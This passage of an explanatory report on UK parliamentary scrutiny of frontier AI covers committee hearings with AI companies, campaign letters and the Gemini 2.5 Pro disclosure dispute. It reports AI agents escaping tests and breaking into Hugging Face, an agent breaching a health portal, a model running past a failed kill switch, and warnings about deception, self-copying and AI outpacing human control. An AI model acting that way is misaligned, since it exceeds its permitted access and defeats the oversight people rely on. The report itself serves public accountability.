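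At his first appearance, on 30 November, Burnham read out parts of a letter he had received from AISI over the weekend. AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote that AI companies were now using AI to build their next models and that this trend was accelerating. They said it was highly uncertain how far the trend would go, but one possibility was recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI with no human involvement. They concluded, again warning that they were uncertain, that if nothing changes AI might improve too quickly for people to keep it under control, LBC reported.

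AISI told Burnham that current safety techniques have significant limitations, and that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The Seoul commitments require companies to apply safeguards that keep risks below thresholds the companies set themselves. If AISI is right, a company could follow its framework conscientiously and still not know whether its safeguards will be adequate for its next model.

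The government published the four-page letter on the afternoon of the hearing, and Burnham's two-page *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026) followed that evening. The public therefore got an official assessment that would otherwise have remained private advice or come out later. However, Burnham chose to disclose it without the committee forcing him to.

He also told MPs that a recent cyber-attack on the Department for Work and Pensions had probably involved AI, given its speed and nature. He said the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Some of that increase may come from better detection or greater willingness to report, and Burnham's figure does not separate these from a real rise in attacks.

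The prime minister listed four aims for the proposed Manchester Compact, an international agreement. The first is that people can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. The second is that developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents. The third is that independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks. The fourth is that the public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors cannot get hold of it. The second and third aims resemble clauses VII and VIII of the Seoul commitments, but would add prompt incident reporting and checks that do not depend on the company's consent.

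For now, Burnham depends on the companies' consent. In the two days before the hearing he spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and he planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI. He asked the companies to be transparent and responsible and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The domestic measures in the same announcement concern cyber defence and include a bill that would require essential services, data centres and managed IT providers to report serious attacks within 24 hours. A hospital trust would therefore have a deadline for reporting a serious attack by an AI agent, but the company that built the agent would have no deadline for reporting its escape. In ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company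 Datactic, argued that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country, because the developers are unlikely to open up voluntarily.

The session produced no commitment to legislate on frontier models, at least in these accounts of it. But MPs can now quote the prime minister's own aims and ask why British law requires none of them.

### All-party parliamentary groups

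MPs and peers who want to understand AI better, or to work on it with other parties, can join an all-party parliamentary group. There are several hundred, on subjects from individual countries to diseases and sports. To use the name, a group must register, elect officers from among its members and follow House of Commons rules. Parliament gives the groups no money or staff, so many rely on an outside organisation as a secretariat to arrange meetings and draft reports.

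This creates an opening for lobbying, which the rules address mainly through disclosure. A group must register benefits worth more than £1,500 in a year from any one source, and larger groups must publish their income and spending. Companies and charities may fund or provide a secretariat if the group declares it, but foreign governments may not.

The APPG on Artificial Intelligence, for example, has two co-chairs, the Labour MP Allison Gardner and the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones. The Big Innovation Centre, a think tank, provides the secretariat. On 26 January 2026 the group met for two hours in a House of Lords committee room to hear five speakers on the future of AI. They were two professors, an executive from the software company IFS, a partner at the law firm Osborne Clarke, and Yann LeCun, who had recently left Meta to start his own AI company.

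APPG AI's *AI Horizon Scanning* (2026), the report of that meeting, found broad agreement that regulation should target how people use AI and not the underlying technology. Most speakers considered superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) a longer-term concern, and there was caution against letting speculative risks distract from present needs. Ten months later, the government's own experts told the prime minister that AI might soon be building its successors.

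"Broad agreement" among five speakers is very weak evidence for an MP, especially as none of them came from AISI, a regulator or any of the four leading developers. They may still have been right about the priorities, and AISI stressed how uncertain it was. The chief executive of the Big Innovation Centre was rapporteur and wrote the preface, and the centre published the report. The report's introduction acknowledges that it leaves out some of the discussion.

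A select committee report looks similar to one from an all-party parliamentary group (APPG) and may cover the same subject, but it has a different standing. The House appoints the committee's members, whereas any member of either House can join an APPG. Parliamentary staff support the committee and help to draft its report, which its members formally agree. The committee can insist on evidence, and witnesses have legal protection for what they say. The government is expected to reply to the committee's report, normally within two months, but does not have to reply to an APPG. An APPG's report must carry a notice that neither House has approved it.

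An MP should therefore check who paid for an APPG's secretariat before quoting its report, and should present the report as the view of the people who spoke. The group's meetings are probably more useful than its reports, because they let MPs without a seat on the relevant committee question specialists and help members from different parties meet. Iqbal Mohamed attended the January meeting, four months before he challenged Narayan in the Commons.

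### Campaign groups and their letters

Campaign groups do much of this organising too. They brief members, draft a text, collect signatures and offer it to a newspaper. Two have been especially active on frontier AI. PauseAI wants a pause in developing the most powerful systems, and ControlAI campaigns against building superintelligence.

On 11 September 2026 ControlAI published a letter to Burnham from more than 70 MPs and peers. They asked him to support Alex Sobel's private member's bill to ban superintelligence, and to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an international agreement. They wanted a "coalition of the willing" to address what they called a national and international security threat. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former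 head of the civil service, and ranged from Labour's John McDonnell to the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith.

The government answered that the bill was not the right approach. It has moved towards the signatories on their second request, as Burnham told the Liaison Committee in November that AI safety would be at the top of the G20 agenda. The letter probably deserves little credit for that, because the summer's incidents and AISI's advice came in the same few months, and an agreement on human control and transparency is much less than a ban.

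The seventy signatories are about one in twenty of the members of the two Houses, a respectable number for a single letter. Signing commits a member to very little, but such a letter does show ministers and party whips that concern crosses party lines. It also gives newspapers a reason to ask Downing Street for a position, and in this case they got one within days.

ControlAI's letter asked the government for a new law. A year earlier, PauseAI had used the same method to press a company on an existing promise.

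### One case in full: Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, six weeks after the deadline for the Seoul signatories to publish their safety frameworks. Google labelled the model experimental, but anyone could use it, and the company said the model beat its competitors on standard tests by "meaningful margins". Google did not publish a model card until about three weeks later. A specialist in AI governance called the six-page card "meager" and "worrisome", as Nolan (2025) recounts in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. Google would not tell journalists whether AISI had tested the model. A longer technical report came out in late June.

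PauseAI's volunteers then emailed their MPs and asked them to sign a letter. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), dated 29 August, accused Google DeepMind of failing to honour the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and called the release "a troubling breach of trust". The signatories demanded that Google DeepMind treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish a timetable for safety reports on all future models, and state for each release which governments and independent testers had examined the model and when.

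Nolan gives the number of signatories as 60, but PauseAI's page lists 63. Of those, 36 sit at Westminster, 14 as MPs (about 2% of the Commons) and 22 in the House of Lords. The other 27 belong to the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Phrases such as "60 UK lawmakers" are accurate, but a reader could easily take them to mean 60 MPs. Nolan also dates the Seoul summit to February 2024, three months too early.

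#### What Google said

A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune on the day of the letter that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. The spokesperson said all its models, including Gemini 2.5, went through strict safety testing, including by AISI and other outside bodies. The company told Time magazine that it had shared Gemini 2.5 with AISI only after releasing it on 25 March, and named three other outside testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

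Both statements can be true, but a reader of the first would probably assume that AISI had checked the model before its public release, which is the point of having AISI test models. The second statement came after the model had been in public use for five months.

#### Which clauses Google may have broken

The letter names only clause VIII as breached, but it also quotes phrases from clauses I and VII, and some of its charges are stronger than others.

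| Clause | The complaint | Google's best answer |
|---|---|---|
| I, on assessing risks before deployment | The company released the model with no published assessment, and AISI had not seen it | The clause requires an assessment but not its publication. Companies should consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" |
| VII, on transparency | The model card was late and said almost nothing about outside testing | The clause sets no date, and a fuller report followed in June |
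| VIII, on explaining the role of outsiders | Google refused to say whether governments had taken part, even when journalists asked | The clause can be read as covering the company's general process, not every model, and Google did name its testers in August |

The signatories slightly overstated clause I. They wrote that Google had committed to safety tests before deployment with input from independent evaluators as appropriate. Under the clause, companies assess the risks themselves before deployment and should consider the results of outside evaluations as appropriate. Its examples of outside evaluators include a company's home government, which for Google is the American one. So the Seoul text did not clearly entitle AISI to access Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. The pledge to let governments test models before release was made at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the letter does not mention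 it.

#### Was it serious?

On the evidence for clauses I and VII, the breach looks minor, or may not have been a breach. Google was late with a document, but it had never promised a date for it. It presumably ran its own tests before release, and the letter's signatories did not allege that the model had harmed anyone. Google was also not unusual. Meta's model card for Llama 4 had about as little detail, and OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model. Some people who follow these companies closely accepted that Google had not fully complied, but doubted that these commitments mattered much.

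The delay was arguably serious because a report published three weeks after a release comes too late to inform decisions about using the model in those weeks, and an AISI test after the release cannot persuade the company to postpone it. Google said Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead of its rivals, so it was the sort of model the commitments were meant to cover. Google had also helped to establish the standard. If a company with its resources treats the first months of public use as an experiment to which the promises do not yet apply, every other signatory can do the same by labelling its releases "experimental".

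Google's refusal to discuss AISI's role is harder to excuse than its delay. Clause VIII requires very little, and Google could have met it with a sentence in March. The clause could fairly be read as not applying to individual models, but then the public would learn almost nothing from it, because a company could describe a careful general process and skip it whenever it was in a hurry.

Nobody had the authority to choose between these readings, so the question stayed where the newspapers left it.

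#### What changed afterwards

Google partly met the third demand by disclosing who had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and that AISI became involved late. On the other two, the reply Nolan quotes neither defines deployment nor gives a timetable for future reports.

AISI's access to Google's models then improved. It received Gemini 3 before release, according to the January 2026 question, and the government signed its memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025. AISI describes a new research agreement with the company as an expansion of their collaboration. The letter may have contributed, since it made the gap public and embarrassing. But AISI and the company already had a relationship, a memorandum takes time to negotiate, and neither side has said that the letter played a part.

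Google could also go back to late access with its next model without breaking any law, and an MP might not find out. The January question took Google's provision of Gemini 3 as a known fact and covered only four other developers, and Narayan declined to give the same information about them.

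## Committee inquiries and hearings with the companies

A select committee can invite a company's representatives to answer MPs' questions in public, with a transcript. This lets MPs ask follow-up questions, which the MPs and peers who signed PauseAI's letter to Google DeepMind never got to do. On 13 October 2026 the BIST Committee questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta together, between a panel of former insiders and a panel of officials that included the head of AISI.

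### How an inquiry runs

Committees choose their own subjects, and ministers cannot stop an inquiry. MPs elect the chairs of most Commons committees by secret ballot, so even a chair from the governing party, such as Liam Byrne, does not owe the job to the prime minister. After choosing a subject, the committee usually publishes a list of questions and a call for written evidence, which anyone may answer. Staff read the submissions, summarise them for members and suggest witnesses.

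For its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights received over 70 pieces of written evidence and held ten oral evidence sessions. The witnesses included academics, campaigners, regulators, large technology firms and the AI minister. The committee also appointed a law professor, Karen Yeung, as special adviser.

In an oral evidence session, members take turns questioning a panel of witnesses, often for about an hour. The transcript numbers every question, and the committee's report cites answers by number, so readers can trace a conclusion to the witness whose evidence supports it. If four witnesses share an hour, each gets less than 15 minutes, and a witness who wants to avoid a question can use up much of that time with general remarks.

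Letters suit detailed questions better than hearings do. In September 2025 the Commons Treasury Committee wrote to technology firms including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, because banks increasingly depend on them. It asked how they were preparing for system failures and what they thought of a private member's bill on AI regulation, and said it would publish the replies, according to City AM's *UK Treasury questions OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta over AI in financial services*.

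After the committee has taken evidence, staff draft a report for the chair, and members meet in private to amend it and agree the final text. The report ends with numbered conclusions and recommendations. The government normally replies to each recommendation within two months, and the committee publishes the reply. That deadline is a convention, and a department that misses it faces at most complaints from the chair.

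The JCHR and the BIST Committee worked at very different speeds.

| Stage | JCHR on human rights and AI | BIST Committee on AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Start | July 2025 | Letters to four companies on 22 September 2026; formal launch on 14 October |
| Written evidence | An open call that closed in September 2025 | Ten questions to the companies, then separate calls on particular topics |
| Oral evidence | Ten sessions, the last on 25 February 2026 | Began on 13 October 2026 |
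| Report | 14 September 2026 | Agreed on 10 November and published on 18 November 2026 |
| Government reply due | 14 November 2026 | 18 January 2027 |

Committee recommendations are not binding. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, tell business readers that the JCHR's proposals are not law but may indicate how regulation will develop. The government can reject every recommendation as long as it does so in writing, and companies do not have to reply to a report that criticises them. But MPs can quote a written rejection if events prove it wrong, and MPs and peers often turn recommendations into amendments.

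### Why companies are one step removed

The BIST Committee's job is to examine one government department and its public bodies, not companies such as OpenAI. It can ask a company for evidence that bears on government policy, but it addresses its report to ministers, so even clear proof that a company broke a promise will usually lead to a recommendation that the government act.

Chi Onwurah's letter of 4 September 2026, published by the House of Commons, has the same limitation. She asked Narayan how confident the government was that developers were testing their models robustly enough before deployment. She could expect at most the minister's opinion of the testing, whereas the developers knew how they had done it.

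Byrne met the same problem on 8 July, when his committee was finishing an inquiry into AI and the workforce. The transcript of the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) records him saying that the United States had delayed Britain's access to particular advanced models "in recent weeks" and asking how the country could reduce its dependence. Narayan replied that Britain should buy enough computer chips, find more suppliers and build its own technology in selected areas. He neither confirmed nor disputed the delay, and did not say which models were affected. The hearing was more than two months before the press reported that the White House had asked developers to hold models back from AISI. A witness from one of the companies could have said what the company had withheld and why.

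### What committees said about frontier AI before October 2026

The Commons science committee, which became the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in 2023, began an inquiry into the governance of AI on 20 October 2022 (UK Parliament, *Oral evidence transcript*, 2023), about six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In an interim report in August 2023, the committee listed twelve challenges that AI posed for governments, including a possible large-scale threat to human life. It recommended a tightly focused AI bill in that November's King's Speech, the government's annual list of planned laws, partly because it feared that the EU and the United States would otherwise set the rules. The government did not include an AI bill in the speech.

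The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's final report, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), was more cautious about legislation. Members agreed it on 23 May 2024, two days after the Seoul commitments and one day after Rishi Sunak called a general election, so they addressed it to the next government. They advised that government to be ready to legislate if existing regulators and voluntary commitments proved insufficient. They were firmer about testing. They were concerned by suggestions that AISI could not get access to some models before release, and asked the next government to name any developer that had refused. In January 2026, Narayan declined to say which companies had given AISI their latest models, which he could hardly have done if ministers had accepted that principle.

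The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee reported on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, in February 2024. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the committee thought the government's approach had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety and should do more to promote the technology's opportunities. It also warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the companies it is supposed to control. ITPro's *The UK government's AI goals are being stifled by 'apocalyptic concerns'* reported that peers were more worried about cyber-attacks, terrorism and child sexual exploitation material than about threats to human existence, which they considered exaggerated.

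The same peers nevertheless wanted mandatory safety tests for high-risk, high-impact models. They also accepted that catastrophic risks "cannot be ruled out", according to *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*, a summary by techUK, the technology industry's trade body. A model that makes cyber-attacks much easier is worth testing even if nobody expects it to end civilisation. An MP who wants compulsory testing can therefore cite the Lords report to colleagues who find talk of extinction far-fetched.

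The Joint Committee on Human Rights (JCHR) started out less sure that regulation could work. At a hearing in January 2026, its chair described the subject to witnesses as "the regulation, if it is possible, of artificial intelligence", according to a transcript published by UK Parliament. Lord Alton chaired the committee's last session on 25 February. Onwurah attended as a guest, according to the committee's *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026).

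By then several regulators had told the committee that their main problem was a lack of resources, not of legal powers, according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*. The committee still concluded that the UK needs a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. The regulators may well have been right about their own fields, but none of them is responsible for testing general-purpose models before release, and more money would not have changed that.

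The JCHR wanted legislation mainly because of concerns about discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get redress, and gave examples such as sexualised deepfakes and software that profiles prisoners. It finished taking evidence almost five months before OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and acknowledged that no report could keep pace with such developments. Its case for a bill therefore does not depend on AI agents escaping tests, the issue that dominated the news that month.

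### The letters of 22 September

A week after the JCHR's report, Byrne wrote to Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to invite them to a hearing, which they could have declined. He asked them to confirm by 29 September and to answer the committee's questions in writing beforehand. Some news outlets, including LBC in *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns*, said MPs had "summoned" the companies, but a summons is a formal order, which the next section covers.

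There were ten questions, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026) (roughly, "OpenAI and Anthropic asked the British Parliament to regulate them"). They covered compulsory safety tests, AISI's access to models and training data, and the personal responsibility of executives who approve a model's release. The committee gave a sample in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026):

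- Should companies decide for themselves whether a model is powerful enough to need independent testing, or should the law require testing before release?
- Do companies accept mandatory reporting of serious incidents, including deception by a model, unauthorised copying of itself, the defeat of safeguards and signs that human control may be failing?
- What stops competition from producing a race to the bottom on safety, and which international requirements should be mandatory?

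The question about incidents is the best of the three. A witness can answer it yes or no, and it defines incidents precisely enough that a company could not easily say yes and later claim to have meant something narrower. A witness could discuss the race to the bottom at length without committing to anything.

Before the hearing, Byrne had written in the letters that recent warnings from industry leaders and whistleblowers showed that Britain's policy framework was "not yet fit for the future". Afterwards he told Wired that he had wanted to expose the differences between the companies and show that voluntary self-regulation could not be trusted, according to Infobae. Chairs are entitled to their opinions, but the hearing was designed partly to make a case, and the press coverage, which most people will rely on, concentrated on the disagreements he was looking for.

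The companies had reasons to attend, not least that any company that stayed away would have left its rivals to speak for the industry. Earlier in September, an engineer, Jacob Coxon, had resigned from Anthropic, warning that the people building superintelligence believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to slow down. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI publicly agreed, according to *AI Round-Up* (2026), a digest of the month by the law firm Fladgate. More than 20 countries had backed a Finnish-led call for mandatory testing of frontier models before release, but the UK had not signed, according to Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*.

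### What the former insiders said

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee met at Portcullis House. Its *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists the first four witnesses as Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the researcher Aengus Lynch, Steven Adler of Guidelight AI Standards and Geoffrey Irving of Resolution. Infobae described all four as former employees turned whistleblowers.

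Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, told MPs that "the risk tolerance across the industry is catastrophically high". He said he resigned because he came to believe that OpenAI would not behave responsibly as it tried to build superintelligence. He also said that he had felt pressure to soften his public statements and that the company had stopped the publication of some internal research and forecasts. Adler described resistance inside OpenAI to calling its technology "dangerous" (Koopman, 2026, *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*).

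Adler also acknowledged that OpenAI's culture might have changed since he left in late 2024. This matters because by October 2026 neither man had seen the company from the inside for about two years. OpenAI has since reorganised its safety work and rewritten its framework. Koopman also reports a claim that MPs had even less chance of testing. A former OpenAI researcher described an Anthropic employee who put the chance of AI plotting against humanity at 5%.

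The allegation about unpublished research is more useful. The committee could ask OpenAI for a list of the safety studies and forecasts it decided not to publish, with reasons. The former employees also described contractual restrictions and financial disincentives that discourage staff from raising concerns, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. These would appear in written agreements, so the committee could ask a company to produce its standard contract or explain why it won't.

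A company's own representative is unlikely to tell MPs that management held back a worrying forecast, so a committee that wants to hear about such things has few people to ask besides former employees. These witnesses may have grievances, and some have built new careers on criticising their old employers.

### What the companies said about binding rules

The four companies sent policy executives: Tom Duff Gordon from OpenAI, Owen Larter from Google DeepMind, Rob Sherman from Meta and Lord Booth-Smith from Anthropic. Booth-Smith is a member of the House of Lords and was Rishi Sunak's chief of staff when Sunak's government created AISI.

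Booth-Smith gave the plainest answer when MPs asked whether AI safety now needed a legal framework. He said that the rules should be mandatory and that voluntary commitments were not enough. This is consistent with Anthropic's reasoning in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause partly because its rivals might carry on. A law that bound every developer would remove that concern. His answer is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's decision, six weeks before the hearing, to give Mythos 5.1 to American testers while withholding it from AISI.

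Duff Gordon was more guarded, but he said some elements should be mandatory, beginning with incident reporting, and supported a legal framework and an international convention. He said relying on voluntary commitments was not a good long-term plan for the risks of the most advanced models. OpenAI had already conceded this on 5 October, when his colleague Morgan Dwyer told New York's city council that voluntary commitments and self-regulation were insufficient, according to ABC Color's *Las empresas de IA defienden sus controles de seguridad ante el Concejo* (2026).

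The next day, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company would support mandatory disclosure. OpenAI had taken three months to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a public health portal. Kwon said staff had been trying to work out a standard for disclosure decisions, and that a law could set one. "The representatives of society need to make more decisions," he said, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*. An Anthropic executive told the inquiry that his company was also open to such a law.

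Google DeepMind did not endorse binding rules. When asked whether he supported a mandatory legal framework, Larter said the company's priority was to work on standards, Infobae reported. This leaves the company's position unclear, since standards can be voluntary or enforced by a regulator. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had backed Amodei's call for a slowdown the previous month, but Amodei's proposals covered outside evaluators and co-ordination between developers and between governments, which a company could support while opposing a British statute.

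Meta's position had hardly changed since February, when Sherman gave evidence to the JCHR. He told that committee that the UK's strategy was "a really thoughtful and sensible approach" and that Meta does not build separate AI models for different countries. In October he welcomed the fact that Britain was not starting from a blank page, because it already had regulators for particular sectors. The government makes the same argument for regulating AI at the point of use. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had taken a similar line in September when, according to Fladgate, he argued that developers already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace.

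Anthropic and OpenAI probably believe some of what they say in favour of regulation, and supporting a law has little downside for them while the government has no bill to put before Parliament. Some people suspect instead that large companies ask for regulation because smaller rivals could not afford to comply. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, warned in September that AI companies lobbying for new rules while seeking exemptions from competition law might look like "moat digging". The peers who warned about regulatory capture in 2024 had a similar concern. But Google and Meta are much larger than Anthropic and would gain at least as much from a moat, and they did not ask for regulation.

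The hearing gave MPs enough to ask each company a narrower question.

| Company | Answer on binding rules, 13 October 2026 | What MPs could ask next |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes. Voluntary commitments are not enough | Would it support a law that had required it to give AISI Mythos 5.1 before release? |
| OpenAI | Yes for some rules, starting with incident reporting | Which other rules, and do they include independent testing before release? |
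| Google DeepMind | No direct answer. Its priority is standards | Should a regulator be able to enforce those standards? |
| Meta | No endorsement. It pointed to existing regulators | Which existing UK regulator can examine a model before Meta releases it? |

### Assurances and checkable answers

As evidence that OpenAI takes safety seriously, Duff Gordon said it had scrapped the release of its latest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because "it didn't refuse enough, it hadn't progressed enough with alignment", meaning that the model complied with too many requests it should have turned down and did not follow its developers' intentions reliably enough (LBC's *OpenAI 'not racing to the bottom' on AI safety, MPs told*). The public had known about the cancellation since the end of September. MPs can check his explanation by asking AISI whether it tested the model and saw the same faults. If it did, that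 would be good evidence that OpenAI had acted on a bad result, though MPs still would not know how many other bad results the company had decided to accept.

Booth-Smith's main assurance was that Anthropic thought its deployed models were safe and had protections in place. The summer's incidents happened while companies were testing or developing models, so an assurance about deployed models could be accurate and still leave out the activity that had alarmed MPs. He was franker about what the technology can do, saying that Anthropic's Mythos model was finding tens of thousands of software vulnerabilities a month and that AI could possibly cause real harm by helping people make biological or chemical weapons. The vulnerability figure is specific enough to check with the organisations that received the reports, but it measures the model's power and has little bearing on whether Anthropic controls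 it well.

In response to MPs' questions, the companies made new promises about what they would do if MI5, MI6, GCHQ or AISI told them that a model was dangerous. Duff Gordon said OpenAI would investigate at once and, where it controlled the model, could pause its deployment or training or decide not to release it. Booth-Smith said Anthropic would withdraw a model if one of the agencies presented convincing evidence. Both added that their companies do not always control a model that another company hosts, according to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*, a Polish report of the exchange.

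Neither company has to keep this promise, and each would decide for itself whether the evidence was convincing. "Could pause" is also weaker than "would pause". A company that wanted to stop a model might still find it difficult. Fladgate records an incident on 20 September in which an automated kill switch failed and a model ran for over two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. However, the promise names the British bodies whose warnings count, which the Seoul commitments do not. If it later emerged that AISI had warned Anthropic about a model and the company had kept selling it, MPs could quote Booth-Smith's answer.

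The companies also told MPs that they would not release unsafe models. In its summary of the committee's evidence, the Society for Computers & Law observes that they apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them. A week earlier, Julie Menin, the chair of New York's city council, had asked witnesses from the same four companies, who were under oath, to promise not to launch a model that failed either an internal test or an evaluation by an outsider the company had not chosen. Dwyer replied that OpenAI would not launch models "that we do not consider safe", according to ABC Color's Spanish account of the hearing. That answer left the judgement with OpenAI. MPs who receive a similar assurance should ask who decides whether a model is safe.

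### What the officials said

The final panel consisted of Henry de Zoete, a director of AISI; Cat Little, the most senior civil servant in the Cabinet Office; and Alexandra Jones, a director general in the business department. Civil servants speak to committees on behalf of ministers and cannot promise a change of policy, but they can confirm current policy.

MPs asked Little whether the whole regime was voluntary, and she said that for the moment it was. De Zoete told them that AISI cannot stop a company from publishing a model that the institute considers dangerous. He said the institute does not certify, approve or reject models. Specialists already knew this, and it follows from AISI's lack of legal powers, but it was the clearest answer of the afternoon. Ministers have often answered questions about frontier models by saying that AI is already regulated, and an MP who gets that reply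 can now quote the head of the department responsible.

De Zoete's answer also weakens the companies' promise to MPs that they would act if AISI showed them that a model was dangerous. AISI gives developers its findings but does not judge whether a model should be released, so the company has to decide whether the findings amount to a warning. Outsiders rarely see those findings in full, so they would struggle to tell whether a company had ignored a warning.

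While the company executives were giving evidence, the head of MI5, Ken McCallum, was nearby delivering his annual speech on threats to the country. He said his greatest concern about the misuse of AI was its potential to transform biological weapons, though this had not yet happened. Byrne, speaking to reporters, contrasted that warning with Little's admission. The two statements are in tension, although McCallum was describing a possible danger, not recommending a law.

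The hearing may also have influenced the government a little before it began. Ministers made their announcements on AISI's access to new models and on stronger protections only the day before. They may have planned both anyway, as Narayan was giving a speech that day, but departments like to have something to cite when their officials are about to face questions.

Byrne's committee got its most precise fact about company conduct that autumn from de Zoete's letter about Mythos 5.1, which Kelly reported in September, rather than from the much-publicised hearing. The hearing was better at getting companies to take positions in front of each other, which a letter to one company cannot do.

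### The inquiry that stays open

On 14 October the committee announced that the hearing had opened a long-term inquiry. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), Byrne summed up the evidence as whistleblower warnings, "disarray among the tech giants" over rules, and officials' admission that the government had not decided how or when to act.

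This inquiry will stay open as individual pieces of work finish, whereas a normal inquiry ends with its report and the committee may not return to the subject for months, if at all. The committee plans to use short evidence sessions, letters, visits and focused reports, timed to influence decisions by the government, regulators and companies. It will ask for written evidence on one topic at a time. It also said it would compare what it hears about companies' safety testing and incident reporting with the protections in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, the government's bill on the security of essential services.

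The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST) Committee agreed the first report from its inquiry, *Guardrails for growth* (HC 689), four weeks after the hearing. The committee has eleven members, seven from Labour and two each from the Conservatives and the Liberal Democrats. The report identifies ten gaps in the UK's safeguards and calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill and a regulator separate from AISI, both examined in a later section. The JCHR took much longer, more than six months after its last hearing, by which time AI agents had broken out of their tests and a new government was in office. The BIST Committee had less time to gather written evidence, but its report was ready for MPs to quote before the prime minister faced the Liaison Committee on 30 November.

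The committee has said it will "track recommendations and commitments", return to unanswered questions, and assess changes in policy, regulation and business practice. This could fill a gap, because the British government has never published a regular account of which Seoul signatories have kept their promises. But the announcement does not give dates or specify what the committee will publish, and "commitments" could mean the government's promises, the companies' or both.

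To track commitments, the committee would need to keep a list of specific promises and ask about each one at fixed intervals. Wang and colleagues suggested that companies report six months after making a commitment, and the committee's chair could request such a report by letter without any new law. The October answers would be a good starting point. In April 2027 MPs could ask OpenAI how many incidents it had reported to the UK government since it told the committee that reporting should be mandatory. They could ask Anthropic whether it had given AISI every model since Mythos 5.1, and Google DeepMind what its work on standards had produced. A company could refuse to answer, but its refusal would appear on a public list beside its rivals' replies, which did not happen after the Gemini 2.5 Pro letter.

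Ministers' first response was discouraging for the committee. In a television interview in early December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away, and argued that Britain could lose access to advanced models if it forced companies to submit to tests (Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). Reynolds runs the department that the committee was set up to examine. The government must still reply in writing to each of the committee's recommendations by 18 January 2027.

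## The power to summon witnesses and demand documents

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta attended the hearing of 13 October 2026 voluntarily. Koopman (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic summoned to parliament as AI fears grow*, used both "summoned" and "invited" for the same letters. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee correctly wrote "invited" in its own notice. A committee may issue a summons if an invitation fails.

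An invitation also lets the company choose its witness. Liam Byrne wrote to Tom Duff Gordon (OpenAI), Pip White (head of Anthropic in the UK and Ireland), Koray Kavukcuoglu (a senior vice-president at Google DeepMind) and Derya Matras (a vice-president at Meta), asking each company for an appropriate representative. Only OpenAI sent the person he had written to, and the other three sent policy executives. Kavukcuoglu, a researcher by background, could probably have told MPs more about how Google DeepMind tests its models than the executive it sent.

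### From an invitation to a finding of contempt

Standing Order No. 152, the Commons rule that sets up the departmental select committees, gives them the power "to send for persons, papers and records". The Joint Committee on Human Rights (JCHR) has the same power under a separate order. White explains in *In contempt?* that the House of Commons delegates its own authority to its committees, so they can order witnesses within the UK to attend and answer questions. Lords committees have a similar power. Under the Lords' 2015 rulebook, a summons is a last resort, and a committee cannot compel anyone outside the UK's jurisdiction.

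If a witness keeps refusing, a Commons committee can take these steps:

1. The committee repeats its invitation. Staff offer other dates, and the chair may publish a letter of complaint.
2. The committee issues a summons to a named person, or orders someone to hand over particular documents. The Serjeant at Arms, the official responsible for order in the Commons, can deliver it.
3. The committee reports the refusal to the House, which can order the witness to attend.
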